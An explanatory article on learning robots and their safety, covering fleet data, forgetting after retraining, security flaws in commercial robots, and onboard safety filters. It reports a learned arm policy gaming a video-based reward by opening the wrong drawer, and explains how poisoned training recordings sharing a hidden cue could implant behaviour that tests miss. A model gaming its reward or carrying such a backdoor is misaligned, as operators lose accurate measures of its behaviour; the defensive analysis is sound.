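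Real robots are also getting better at coping with changes in camera position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a model to produce the same movement from different views of the same moment. This improved results with real cameras in unfamiliar positions, including positions outside the range of the paired training views. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), a robot worked on household tasks while a person held the camera and moved it. Camera position therefore looks like a problem engineers can solve, but they had to identify it first, and they cannot train for a disturbance that nobody has thought of or recorded.

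### Why a very large amount of data still leaves surprises

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation on the road, such as a loose horse on a slip road, and that each kind occurs once in 10 million miles on average. A car then meets one kind or another about every 1,000 miles. If the encounters are random, the chance that a particular kind is still missing from the data after $M$ miles is

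$$P(\text{unseen}) = e^{-M/10{,}000{,}000}$$

After 10 million miles, this is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, so about 3,700 kinds are still missing, and a car meets one of them about every 2,700 miles. After 50 million miles, only about 67 kinds are missing, and a car meets one about every 150,000 miles. One driver might never cover that distance, but a fleet that drives a million miles a day would still meet one of these missing kinds about seven times a day.

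The model is too optimistic because every kind in it is equally common. Suppose there are another 10,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion miles. After 50 million miles of data, 95% of these are still missing, and a car meets an unseen kind, common or rare, about every 62,000 miles. Collecting ten times as much data, 500 million miles in total, only increases this distance to about 165,000 miles. By then the data covers the common kinds, and the remaining ones are so rare that data about them builds up very slowly.

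The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because an unseen situation need not cause a failure. A car that brakes for any large object in its lane can brake for a horse without having seen one. On the other hand, a single recording of a situation may not be enough to learn from. The list of situations also changes as new vehicles and road layouts appear. Encounters are not random either, since they depend on where the cars drive, and 50 million miles in a desert city would include very little snow. The figures are therefore not a forecast for any real fleet.

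### What a fleet gains by pooling its data

The same arithmetic is the best argument for fleet learning. In a year, a car that covers 10,000 miles encounters only about ten of the original 10,000 kinds, and it would need a thousand years to collect 10 million miles of data. A thousand such cars collect that much in one year, and every car can then benefit from the data any one of them collected. *Learning while Deploying* makes the same argument for robot arms, since each robot encounters only a small part of the conditions the whole fleet works in.

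*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that training on the fleet's own attempts raised the average success rate over five tasks from 81.0% to 97.3% on two robots that had contributed no data. The hardest task was packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. The success rate for this task rose from 79.2% to 86.7% with data from 16 robots, 92.5% with 32 and 98.3% with 96. People who steered the robots by hand succeeded 75% of the time.

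Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets had both more data and more varied data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The choice of data also made a large difference. When one robot failed, the training software searched the whole fleet's records for similar moments in successful attempts and used those more often. Without this search, the result for 16 robots fell from 86.7% to 64.2%.

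### Behaviour from one robot or one city, used in another

Training on data from too few robots can make a model much worse. At an earlier stage of the same project, people corrected the robots' mistakes by hand, and the researchers trained the model on those corrections. Before this training, the model completed 63.3% of its attempts to assemble a stool. After training on corrections from a single robot, it succeeded in 2 of 120 attempts on the two test robots. With corrections from four robots, it succeeded in 80% of attempts.

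All of these robots were the same product, the AgiBot G2. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the model had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Robots of different designs differ far more. Gao and colleagues note that one arm may be unable to reach a position that another reaches easily.

Driverless cars face a similar problem in a new city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on recordings of people driving in Boston and tested it in simulation on streets in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The policy reached its goal in 42% of the test scenarios.

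The researchers then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and filled it with copies of the policy. Each copy gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the human driving style it had learned in Boston. Success rose to over 90% without any recordings of Singaporean drivers. This is encouraging because maps are much cheaper to obtain than recordings. Some of the remaining failures would be harmless, such as arriving late, but the scenarios last only nine seconds each, so a failure rate of even a few per cent would be far too high for a real car.

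Other policies transfer much worse. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares policies trained in one simulated town and tested in four others. Three of the policies had average success rates of 5.8%, 6.8% and 14.3%. The one with the lowest success rate also had the gentlest collisions of the three, averaging 4.9 kilometres per hour compared with about 11 for the other two. Success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to which policy is safest.

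A car could also adapt while it drives. Fang and colleagues tested a method that adjusts about 0.1% of a driving model's weights in roughly 20 milliseconds. It keeps an adjustment only if the new weights would have predicted the car's own recent movement better. Under severe disturbances, such as dense fog, the method on average recovered 36% of the lost accuracy in the planned path and removed 30% of the increase in collisions. These tests used recorded drives, so the model never controlled the car. As with streamed weights, nobody could test each version before a car used it.

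### When retraining makes a robot worse

A company that retrains a robot's model to add a new skill may damage an old skill. Engineers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues demonstrated it on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026). They taught the robot-control model π0.5 five tasks one after another, with 500 demonstrations of each, and scored each task from 0 to 100 by how many steps the arm completed.

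Separate models, each trained on one task, averaged 86.9, while the single model that learned all five tasks in turn averaged 31.4. It scored 85 on the last task but 20 on the first and 0 on the second, because when $D$ contains only the newest task, weights that ruin performance on the older tasks do not increase the training loss.

The remedy is to mix some old demonstrations into the new training, which raised the average to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average, provided that training used them often enough.

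Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is without this remedy. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large models forget relatively little. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when a model learns from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, but much more when it copies demonstrations. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting, though in models that interpret images and text rather than control robots.

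Zhu and colleagues argue that the simulated tests behind the more optimistic results use tasks that are too similar, and that some of these tasks may have appeared in the models' earlier training. The objection seems fair, and for models that learn from demonstrations, the results on real robot arms deserve more weight than the simulated ones.

Mixing in old data takes little effort, so a careful company should be able to avoid a collapse like the fall from 86.9 to 31.4. A smaller loss in one skill is harder to notice, especially if other skills improve at the same time. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on corrections from 16 robots instead of 8 raised success at packing phones from 65.0% to 67.5%, but cut success at assembling stools from 80.0% to 63.3%. With 120 attempts per result, the rise could easily be chance, but the fall is too large for that. Only a test of stool assembly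 could reveal that the extra data had made the robots worse at it.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

A robot that learns from its own attempts is trained to raise a score. If the score differs from what people want, training will raise the score but may make the behaviour worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the method, gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. This is usually called reward hacking.

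Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a form of this failure that is easy to miss. They had a simulated arm try to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and scored its attempts with Robometer, a model that estimates from eight frames of video whether the robot did as instructed. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. It also raised the share of attempts in which the arm failed at the task and opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the simulator scored the attempts, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

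The explanation lies in how this kind of training shifts behaviour. In the ideal case, the new frequency of an outcome $x$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is its score and $\beta$ sets how closely the policy stays to its old behaviour. Take some invented scores: 0.8 for a success, 0.75 for the wrong drawer and 0.2 for an attempt that achieves little, with $\beta = 0.5$. If these outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69%, they end at about 34%, 25% and 41%. Successes score highest, yet wrong-drawer failures nearly double, because both replace attempts that scored much lower.

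The usual checks would show nothing wrong, because success went up and Robometer looked accurate. Given one success and one failure from the untrained policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Most failures were easier to tell from successes, so the problem did not show in the overall figure.

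The effect carried over to a real arm, which was tested in 120 attempts for each type of training. Training with Robometer in simulation raised successes from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Luo and colleagues then scored the training attempts on altered images, in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earned a reward, and the real arm then made this mistake in 10.8% of attempts and succeeded in 18.3%. This fix requires redrawing the scene, which is simple in a simulator but much harder with video from a customer's kitchen.

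It is still unclear how common such problems are. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring robots, researchers have barely begun to measure how much a robot policy can be optimised for a learned score before the score stops reflecting how well the robot does the task.

The fleet experiments with 16 and 96 robots used a simpler reward, which recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. This leaves less room for a misleading score, but a robot that knocks over a glass while completing its task still gets the full reward unless someone anticipated the problem and included it in the definition of success. The rules for judging the flower-arranging task in *Learning from Fleet Experience* covered one such side effect by counting an attempt as a failure if the robot moved the vase by more than 2 centimetres.

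## What if someone tampers with the data or the commands?

A slow network, a tilted camera or a badly chosen reward can make a robot misbehave without anyone meaning harm. People can also cause this on purpose. Someone else may be able to send instructions to a company's robots over the same connection the company uses.

### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate acts. Feng and colleagues point out that Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both, and that in robots the consequences are often the same. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, can give a false reading because of an unlucky reflection or because someone has tampered with it, and the resulting collision is the same. *Cybersecurity of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Rodríguez Lera, Fernández Llamas and colleagues, 2016)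 lists unexpected behaviour among the effects that natural events, accidents and attacks can have on a robot.

This overlap makes a security flaw more serious in a robot than in an office computer. *Robot hazards* (2018) argues that a hacked computer mostly does virtual damage, whereas a hacked robot can hurt somebody. It also criticizes manufacturers for neglecting security despite working on safety for decades.

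Deliberate acts still need their own risk estimate. If two independent random faults each affect a robot for one hour in every thousand, they coincide for about one hour in a million, and an engineer might reasonably ignore the combination. But an attacker could cause both at once and choose the worst moment. A combination that almost never happens by accident may therefore be worth testing, especially since a delay and a turned camera did far more harm together than separately in Liu and Thapa Magar's experiment.

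### False sensor signals

A robot's software depends on outside signals, such as satellite navigation, laser reflections and camera images. Feng and colleagues warn that false satellite signals can make a robot misjudge its position and that interference with a lidar can make it worse at detecting obstacles. A drone might then fly to the wrong place while its software reports that it is on course, and a car might brake when nothing is in its way or fail to brake for a person.

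The usual defence against forged messages is authentication, or checking who sent them. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key could have computed, and the receiver verifies it. This works well for messages from a server, but it can't protect a camera or a lidar, because light reflected from a pedestrian carries no code. Engineers instead compare readings from sensors that are hard to falsify in the same way. If the satellite position jumps by 50 metres but the wheels have turned only enough to cover two, the software should treat the satellite position as suspect.

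### Commands from the wrong person

A server that passes on commands needs to check who is asking (authentication) and what that person may do (authorisation). Hotel key cards work similarly, in that every guest's card opens the front door but each opens only one room.

In August 2025, a security researcher found that Pudu Robotics, a large Chinese maker of delivery and cleaning robots, did not check whether logged-in users were authorised to control a particular robot. Anyone with a valid login could send any Pudu robot anywhere, cancel its tasks or change its settings, according to *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025). Some of these robots carry medicines in hospitals, so a false command could have delayed a patient's dose. The researcher put the number of robots in the hundreds of thousands, but Briefly's *Chinese Pudu robots found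 open to hijacking* gives over 100,000 for the company's fleet, which seems the safer figure.

Pudu repaired the flaw within days of its first reply, and no one is reported to have used it to cause harm. BobDaHacker at first accused the company of ignoring weeks of emails, then withdrew the accusation after a meeting. Pudu had not received the early emails and had started the repair once it saw the report.

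In December 2021, the security company Cynerio found serious flaws in the system behind Aethon's TUG robots, which carry supplies around hospitals. The worst flaw let someone without a login connect to the server that controls the robots. CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reports that it had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Aethon worked on fixes with Cynerio and a US government agency before the flaws became public. HHS's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department, then warned hospitals that every version of the server software before version 24 was vulnerable.

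Home robots have had the same problem. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and put together floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

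According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company found the problem in late January, before two researchers reported it, and fixed it without owners having to do anything. DJI attributed the activity it saw mainly to researchers' tests and found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI also promised $30,000 to the engineer who uncovered the flaw.

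The Romo had good security certificates at the time. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists two from 2025, one under a European standard for connected consumer devices and one at the highest level of a rating from the testing company UL Solutions. The European certificate covers things like default passwords and secure updates. A product can meet those requirements even if a server fails to distinguish its owner from thousands of others, so such certificates are probably only modest evidence that the cloud service behind a robot is secure.

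### A lawnmower under someone else's control

The Yarbo case from May 2026 is more worrying because the company's robot is heavy and can carry blades. It runs on tracks, weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) with its mower, and can also push a snowblower. The security researcher Andreas Makris found that thousands of these robots shared one administrator password, so access to one gave access to the others. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* reports that he mapped more than 11,000 of them and that the robots operate in over 30 countries. The radio station WFMD cites a lower figure from his report, roughly 6,000 robots affected at the time.

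*A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes a test at the home of a Yarbo owner in California, who had agreed to it. Hollister, a journalist, lay down in the robot's path, and Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away in Germany, drove it onto his chest and then off again. The blades were still, and the robot drove in reverse so that its tracks would reach him first. The test therefore shows little about how well the robot detects people in front of it, but it does show that someone on another continent could drive it onto a person.

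Hollister also reports Makris's finding that a remote command could release the emergency stop after someone had pressed it. This may be the worst part of the case, because a bystander who presses the button reasonably assumes the machine will stay off.

Yarbo's support staff had told Makris that his robot was "completely secure". The day after Hollister's article appeared, one of the company's founders called the core findings accurate and apologised (Yarbo, 2026). The company switched off the affected remote diagnostic connections and reset the passwords. Yarbo says a later update gave each robot its own credentials and restricted users' commands to robots they own or have permission to use. A stolen credential should now expose one robot instead of all of them. Yarbo kept a form of remote access for its staff, subject to the owner's approval. TechRadar reports that neither Makris nor Hollister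 found the initial measures convincing. Nobody has reported an injury.

### Altered updates

Unlike a false command, which lasts only until the next one, a false update stays on the robot. It could remove a speed limit, switch off an obstacle check or replace the weights of a driving model. Manufacturers guard against this by signing updates. They use a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key before it installs anything. If even one character of the file has changed, the check fails. Secure Boot, a related feature, checks the software each time the robot starts.

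These checks work only if they are switched on. In June 2026 the British company CMR Surgical began recalling two surgeon's consoles for its Versius surgical robot, both in California, because it had forgotten to enable Secure Boot in the factory. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Versius Surgical System US* (2026), an entry in the American medical regulator's database, describes a potential cybersecurity risk and mentions no attack. The company or its distributor was to correct the setting on each console.

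A valid signature proves who made an update, but the update may still be bad. Makris found that Yarbo's own updates reset each robot's administrator password to the shared one, erasing any better password the owner had chosen. The fix also had to come through an update. Disconnecting a robot blocks remote commands but leaves the old weakness in place, so Yarbo asked owners who kept their robots offline to reconnect them briefly for the security update.

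An attacker may also try to block a software fix from reaching the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree that gave someone nearby complete control. Makris, one of the two researchers who found it, warned that an intruder could block updates without the owner knowing, and that one affected robot could spread the problem to others within wireless range. The public demonstration only restarted a robot. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published their findings in September, after the company stopped replying. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

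### Corrupted training data

Someone could also tamper with a robot's behaviour before the robot receives it, by adding misleading recordings to the training data. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the recordings is false, training minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{genuine}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{false}}(\theta)$$

where each $L$ is the average gap between the model's movements and those in one group of recordings. If both groups show the same situations, the genuine majority will usually win. But if the false recordings share a visible cue that the genuine ones lack, the weights can fit both groups at once. The robot then behaves normally until the cue appears, and tests without the cue reveal nothing.

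Models do pick up such cues, as Xing and colleagues' robot arm did with the camera position. A small share of the data can also have a large effect. A few old demonstrations did in Zhu and colleagues' retraining experiment, but only because the researchers replayed them often, which an outsider could not arrange as easily.

In fleet learning, every robot that uploads recordings is another place where false data could enter. The main defence is to log which robot made each recording, when and with which software, and who labelled it. If a robot turns out to be compromised, engineers can then remove its recordings and retrain the model. They cannot tell from these logs whether a recording is misleading, because a genuine robot can film a staged scene. They therefore also have to inspect the data and test the trained model before release, which is hard to do with streamed weights. There seems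 to be no public case of anyone corrupting the training data of a robot on sale, so the danger is so far inferred from how training works.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The best-documented malicious takeovers of civilian robots happened in May 2024, when strangers took control of several Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that one shouted racist abuse in front of a family in Minnesota and another chased its owner's dog around a home in Los Angeles. The total number of vacuums taken over is unknown. The Minnesota owner said he felt shock and fear, but the report mentions no physical injuries.

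Ecovacs suggested that the intruders had used passwords stolen from other websites, and found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. A separate PIN should still have protected the camera and the steering. Two researchers had warned the company that this protection was faulty, and had said so publicly in December 2023, five months before the attacks. Ecovacs later said it had fixed the PIN, but one of the researchers disputed this.

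An attack can also affect patients without reaching a robot. In March 2026 attackers disrupted the internal computer systems of Stryker, which makes the Mako surgical robot. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describes Mako as "not a connected device". Surgical plans can reach it on encrypted drives, and an automatic check displays an error if a plan does not match the expected one. According to Stryker, its products stayed safe to use, but late deliveries forced hospitals to reschedule some operations. The Becker's article *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases* mentions a patient in Boston whom staff had already prepared for hip surgery when it was postponed because a bone-graft kit had not arrived.

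Researchers have found ways to command well over 100,000 robots, while the known malicious takeovers involve a handful of vacuums. There seem to be no public reports of anyone being physically injured by an attack on a civilian robot. Malfunctions have injured people, and Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* mentions a worker whose foot was injured by an out-of-control robot. So far, accidents have been the greater danger, probably in part because a criminal can sell stolen data but gains little from controlling someone else's robot lawnmower.

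We can infer much less about the future from the lack of injuries, because attacks are neither independent nor random. A single person with access to every robot could do nothing for years and then misuse thousands in one afternoon. If robots did cause such injuries independently and at random, each with probability $p$ per year, the chance of no injuries in a year among $N$ robots would be about $e^{-pN}$. One year without an injury among 100,000 robots would then make any $p$ above 3 in 100,000 unlikely, because at that rate the chance of no injuries is only about 5%.

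The robots in the demonstrations are not a representative sample either. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Few people can buy a surgical robot to look for flaws, so the shortage of published flaws is poor evidence that surgical robots are secure.

An outside assessment that DJI published in 2026 found no viable way to hijack two of its drone models, and recommended continued testing. In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78306* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government list of vulnerabilities, described a weakness in DJI drones that might let someone nearby issue flight commands. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because an assessment covers only particular models and software over a limited period.

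People may also have mistaken some attacks for malfunctions. The Minnesota owner first thought the noises from his vacuum were a glitch, and he felt that the Ecovacs employee who called him did not believe him. Without a log of who sent each command, an investigator may be unable to tell an attack from a software fault. Yarbo did not promise to record who used its remote access, when and why, until Makris had published his report.

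## Can the robot itself catch a bad instruction?

A log of commands helps investigators afterwards, but it does not stop a robot from acting on a bad one. The robot often cannot tell whether a command is late, mistaken or forged, but for some dangers it does not need to. A command to drive into a wall is dangerous whoever sent it, so a robot that measures its own distance to the wall can reject the command.

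*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, uses the term "per-robot safety floor" for the protection that remains without any network. The floor includes onboard balance control, limits on contact force, safety filters and falling in a way that limits damage. Every function that uses the network should fall back to it when the connection fails. A wheeled robot that loses its connection can usually stand still, but a humanoid has to keep balancing.

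Yarbo's emergency stop needed no network, yet a remote command could release it. A robot's minimum safety protections must therefore work without a connection and be impossible to override through it.

### Missing commands and old commands

The simplest safeguard is a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives and triggers a fallback if it runs out. PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, has several such timers. When an outside computer steers the drone, PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* requires a "proof of life" signal twice a second. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, the autopilot leaves this mode and lands or takes another preset action.

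The timeout has to be short because a drone that loses its remote control signal keeps flying on the last stick position until the timer runs out, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. But a very short timeout would send the drone home after every brief dropout. PX4 therefore makes most drones hover or circle for a few seconds first, so that the link can recover or the pilot can take over.

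A timer can detect that messages have stopped, but not that their contents are out of date. With one of the two ways of connecting to PX4, the proof-of-life signal and the movement commands are separate messages. If the program that plans the movements crashes while the signal continues, the drone keeps following its last target and no failsafe starts. In a forum post about a monitoring tool, *AI Flight Integrity Observer*, a developer warns of a similar problem on bad links, where correctly formed commands can arrive in bursts or out of date.

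Catching this takes a freshness check, which compares the action age with a limit:

$$t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{obs}} \le A_{\max}$$

The limit $A_{\max}$ depends on how quickly the surroundings can change. For an arm that keeps 28 centimetres away from people, it should be no more than 0.2 seconds, the time someone walking towards the arm takes to close that gap. The time $t_{\text{obs}}$ must be when the robot took the picture. If the server stamps its reply on sending instead, an instruction based on an old picture looks new. The easiest solution is for the server to return the robot's own timestamp with each instruction, which also means the robot's and server's clocks need not agree.

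### How much room does a robot need?

A fresh command from the right sender can still be wrong. Checking its wording helps little because, as Feng and colleagues point out, harmless language can lead to a hazardous movement. A text filter would pass "Bring me the cup" even if the arm would hit somebody on the way.

Fixed limits on speed and force are a cruder check, but they apply to the movement itself. Nguyen, Le and colleagues describe a humanoid that hugs people and helps them stand up, with force limits adjustable between 5 and 15 newtons (roughly the weight of 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms). A fixed speed limit has to suit the most crowded place the robot will visit, so the robot is needlessly slow everywhere else. A safety filter can instead set the speed limit according to the space available.

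Suppose a robot moves at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle. It takes $t$ seconds to detect the obstacle and start braking, and covers a distance $vt$ in that time. It then loses $a$ metres per second of speed every second, so it stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed while braking is $v/2$, which makes the braking distance $v^2/2a$. The robot may proceed only if the clear distance $d$ satisfies

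$$d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels 10 metres while braking. A reaction delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2 metres, for a total of 12. A delay of one second adds 10, for a total of 20.

This is the best argument for putting the filter on the robot. There, $t$ covers only the robot's own sensors, software and brakes. If the decision to brake came from a server, $t$ would include the network and the queue as well. The filter can also solve the inequality for speed:

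$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

With 12 metres clear and a delay of one second, the robot may travel at about 7 metres per second instead of 10.

The rule works only if the numbers in it are right. On a wet surface that halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows from 12 metres to 22. Even with the original braking, the robot needs about 3 metres more if the obstacle is a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. PX4's manual uses the same $v^2/2a$ to work out how far inside a virtual fence a drone should start to stop, and it advises a larger margin for tailwind and errors in the drone's position.

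### Control barrier functions

A robot arm has several joints and may have to avoid several objects at once, so a single braking distance will not do. The general method is a control barrier function. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the braking robot, $h$ could be $d - vt - v^2/2a$. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

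$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. In words, the margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly the less of it is left, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A robot that starts on the safe side then stays there, provided that its sensors and the equations for its motion are right and that a permitted command exists.

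Usually many commands are permitted. The standard filter, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) defines compactly, picks the one closest to the command from the robot's main controller. If that command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

If a gripper is moving towards a glass and $h$ is the gap between them, the inequality means that the gripper may approach at no more than $\alpha h$. With $\alpha$ at 10 per second, the maximum speed is 50 centimetres per second when the gap is 5 centimetres, and 10 centimetres per second when the gap is 1 centimetre. The gripper can move sideways at any speed, since that does not close the gap. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this setting as a choice between a permissive filter that acts only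 at the limit and one that slows the robot well before it.

### What happens with and without a filter

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such a filter to π0.5 and tested it in 32 simulated scenes based on the LIBERO tasks. Each scene had an obstacle near the target or in the arm's way. At the start, a model that interprets images and text names the object most likely to obstruct the arm. Other software locates this object with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, apart from the first.

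In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended the method by covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and using a camera to follow the obstacle as it moves. Besides simulations, Agarwal ran 16 trials with the filter and 16 without it on a small real arm, which did tasks such as putting a sugar cube in a cup while a person carried a bottle or box across its path.

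| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

In simulation, Agarwal's study counts any shift of the obstacle by more than a millimetre as a collision. The share of episodes in which the arm touched the obstacle fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On the real arm, the drop from 11 collisions to 3 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 13 and 11 completed tasks easily could be.

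Hu and colleagues found that the filter also helped the arm finish its tasks, because without it the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. But on long tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter.

These are large improvements for a filter that needs so little computation. Agarwal's filter takes about 2 milliseconds per command on a laptop processor, compared with 177 for one response from π0.5, so a robot that gets its movements from a distant server could still run the filter on board. But a collision rate of over a quarter is far from a guarantee of safety, even though the mathematics behind the filter is sound.

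### Why collisions remain

The proof in *VLSA* assumes that the ellipsoids enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute most of their remaining collisions to sensing errors, such as picking the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size, and some to parts of the arm outside the ellipsoid. Agarwal measured how much sensing matters by moving the obstacle 30 centimetres during the task. The arm collided in 30.3% of episodes when the filter kept using the obstacle's starting position, in 22.4% when a camera tracked it, and in 18.4% when the simulator supplied its exact shape and position. Some of the collisions that remained even with exact data probably happened because the elbow and upper arm had no protection and the filter could only approximate how the forearm would move.

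The choice of sensor can matter more than the choice of filter. In one test in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), the collision rate was 80% with a filter that used only a camera and 20% with one that also used lidar. A filter that shares a sensor with the model can also miss the same hazards. On Agarwal's real arm, both used the same external camera. If glare had hidden the bottle from that camera, the model would have steered the arm into the bottle and the filter would not have stopped it.

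A filter also protects only against hazards that somebody has described to it. In 6 of 624 of Agarwal's episodes, the naming model chose a plausible but wrong phrase and the filter guarded a different object. The average results did not show these failures. *VLPSA* (2026), a study of a filter for a robot's whole body, found that much of the benefit disappeared if the filter ignored the object in the gripper, since a held object can hit things too. A filter that measures distance also cannot detect that an arm is pouring water over a socket or handing a patient the wrong medicine.

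Some designs add a second check for dangers that depend on context. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a fast geometric filter alongside a slower model that monitors the task and reasons about it roughly once a second. That may be fast enough to detect that a cup is full of hot coffee, but it is far too slow to respond to a hand that suddenly enters the workspace.

The filter can also block movements that the task needs. In *VLPSA*, the robot sometimes failed because it tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows mathematically that a filter can create new points where the robot stops and loops that it repeats endlessly. A robot whose goal lies directly behind a pillar may drive up to the pillar and stay there, because the filter cancels the forward motion and the controller never sends a command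 to go around it.

The filter can also make learned behaviour unreliable by putting the robot in situations unlike those in its training data. Hu and colleagues saw the filter push the arm up to heights that were rare in that data, where the model behaved erratically and could not return to its task. Agarwal's filter changed about a quarter of all commands, so such interventions are not rare.

Sometimes no permitted command exists, for example when an obstacle closes in from one side and a wall is on the other. Agarwal's software then carries out the model's original command and records that it did so. This may be acceptable in a laboratory, but a product would need something else to take over.

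### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, provides for such a takeover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a capable but not fully trusted controller, a simple controller that engineers can check thoroughly, and a monitor that decides which of the two drives the motors. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new control software on working systems, which is close to what happens after an over-the-air update. The purpose, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), is to limit a learned controller's actions without having to prove that the controller is correct.

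Nesti and colleagues built this into a small wheeled rover that drove along a corridor:

1. One computer board ran two separate systems. The neural network ran on a system with internet access. The monitor, the simple controller and the connection to the motors were on the other, which had none.
2. The trusted side used only lidar. It reduced up to 300,000 laser points to three distances, one straight ahead and one to each side.
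3. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the simple controller capped its speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second.
4. Closer still, it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the neural network could drive again.

When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands over the internet connection. The rover swerved more, but the trusted side slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end of the corridor without hitting anything.

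This design deals with many of the attacks on robots that researchers have demonstrated, because an intruder who takes over the connected side still can't reach the brakes. It does less against a false lidar signal, which would reach the trusted side directly. The researchers kept the rover's side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops.

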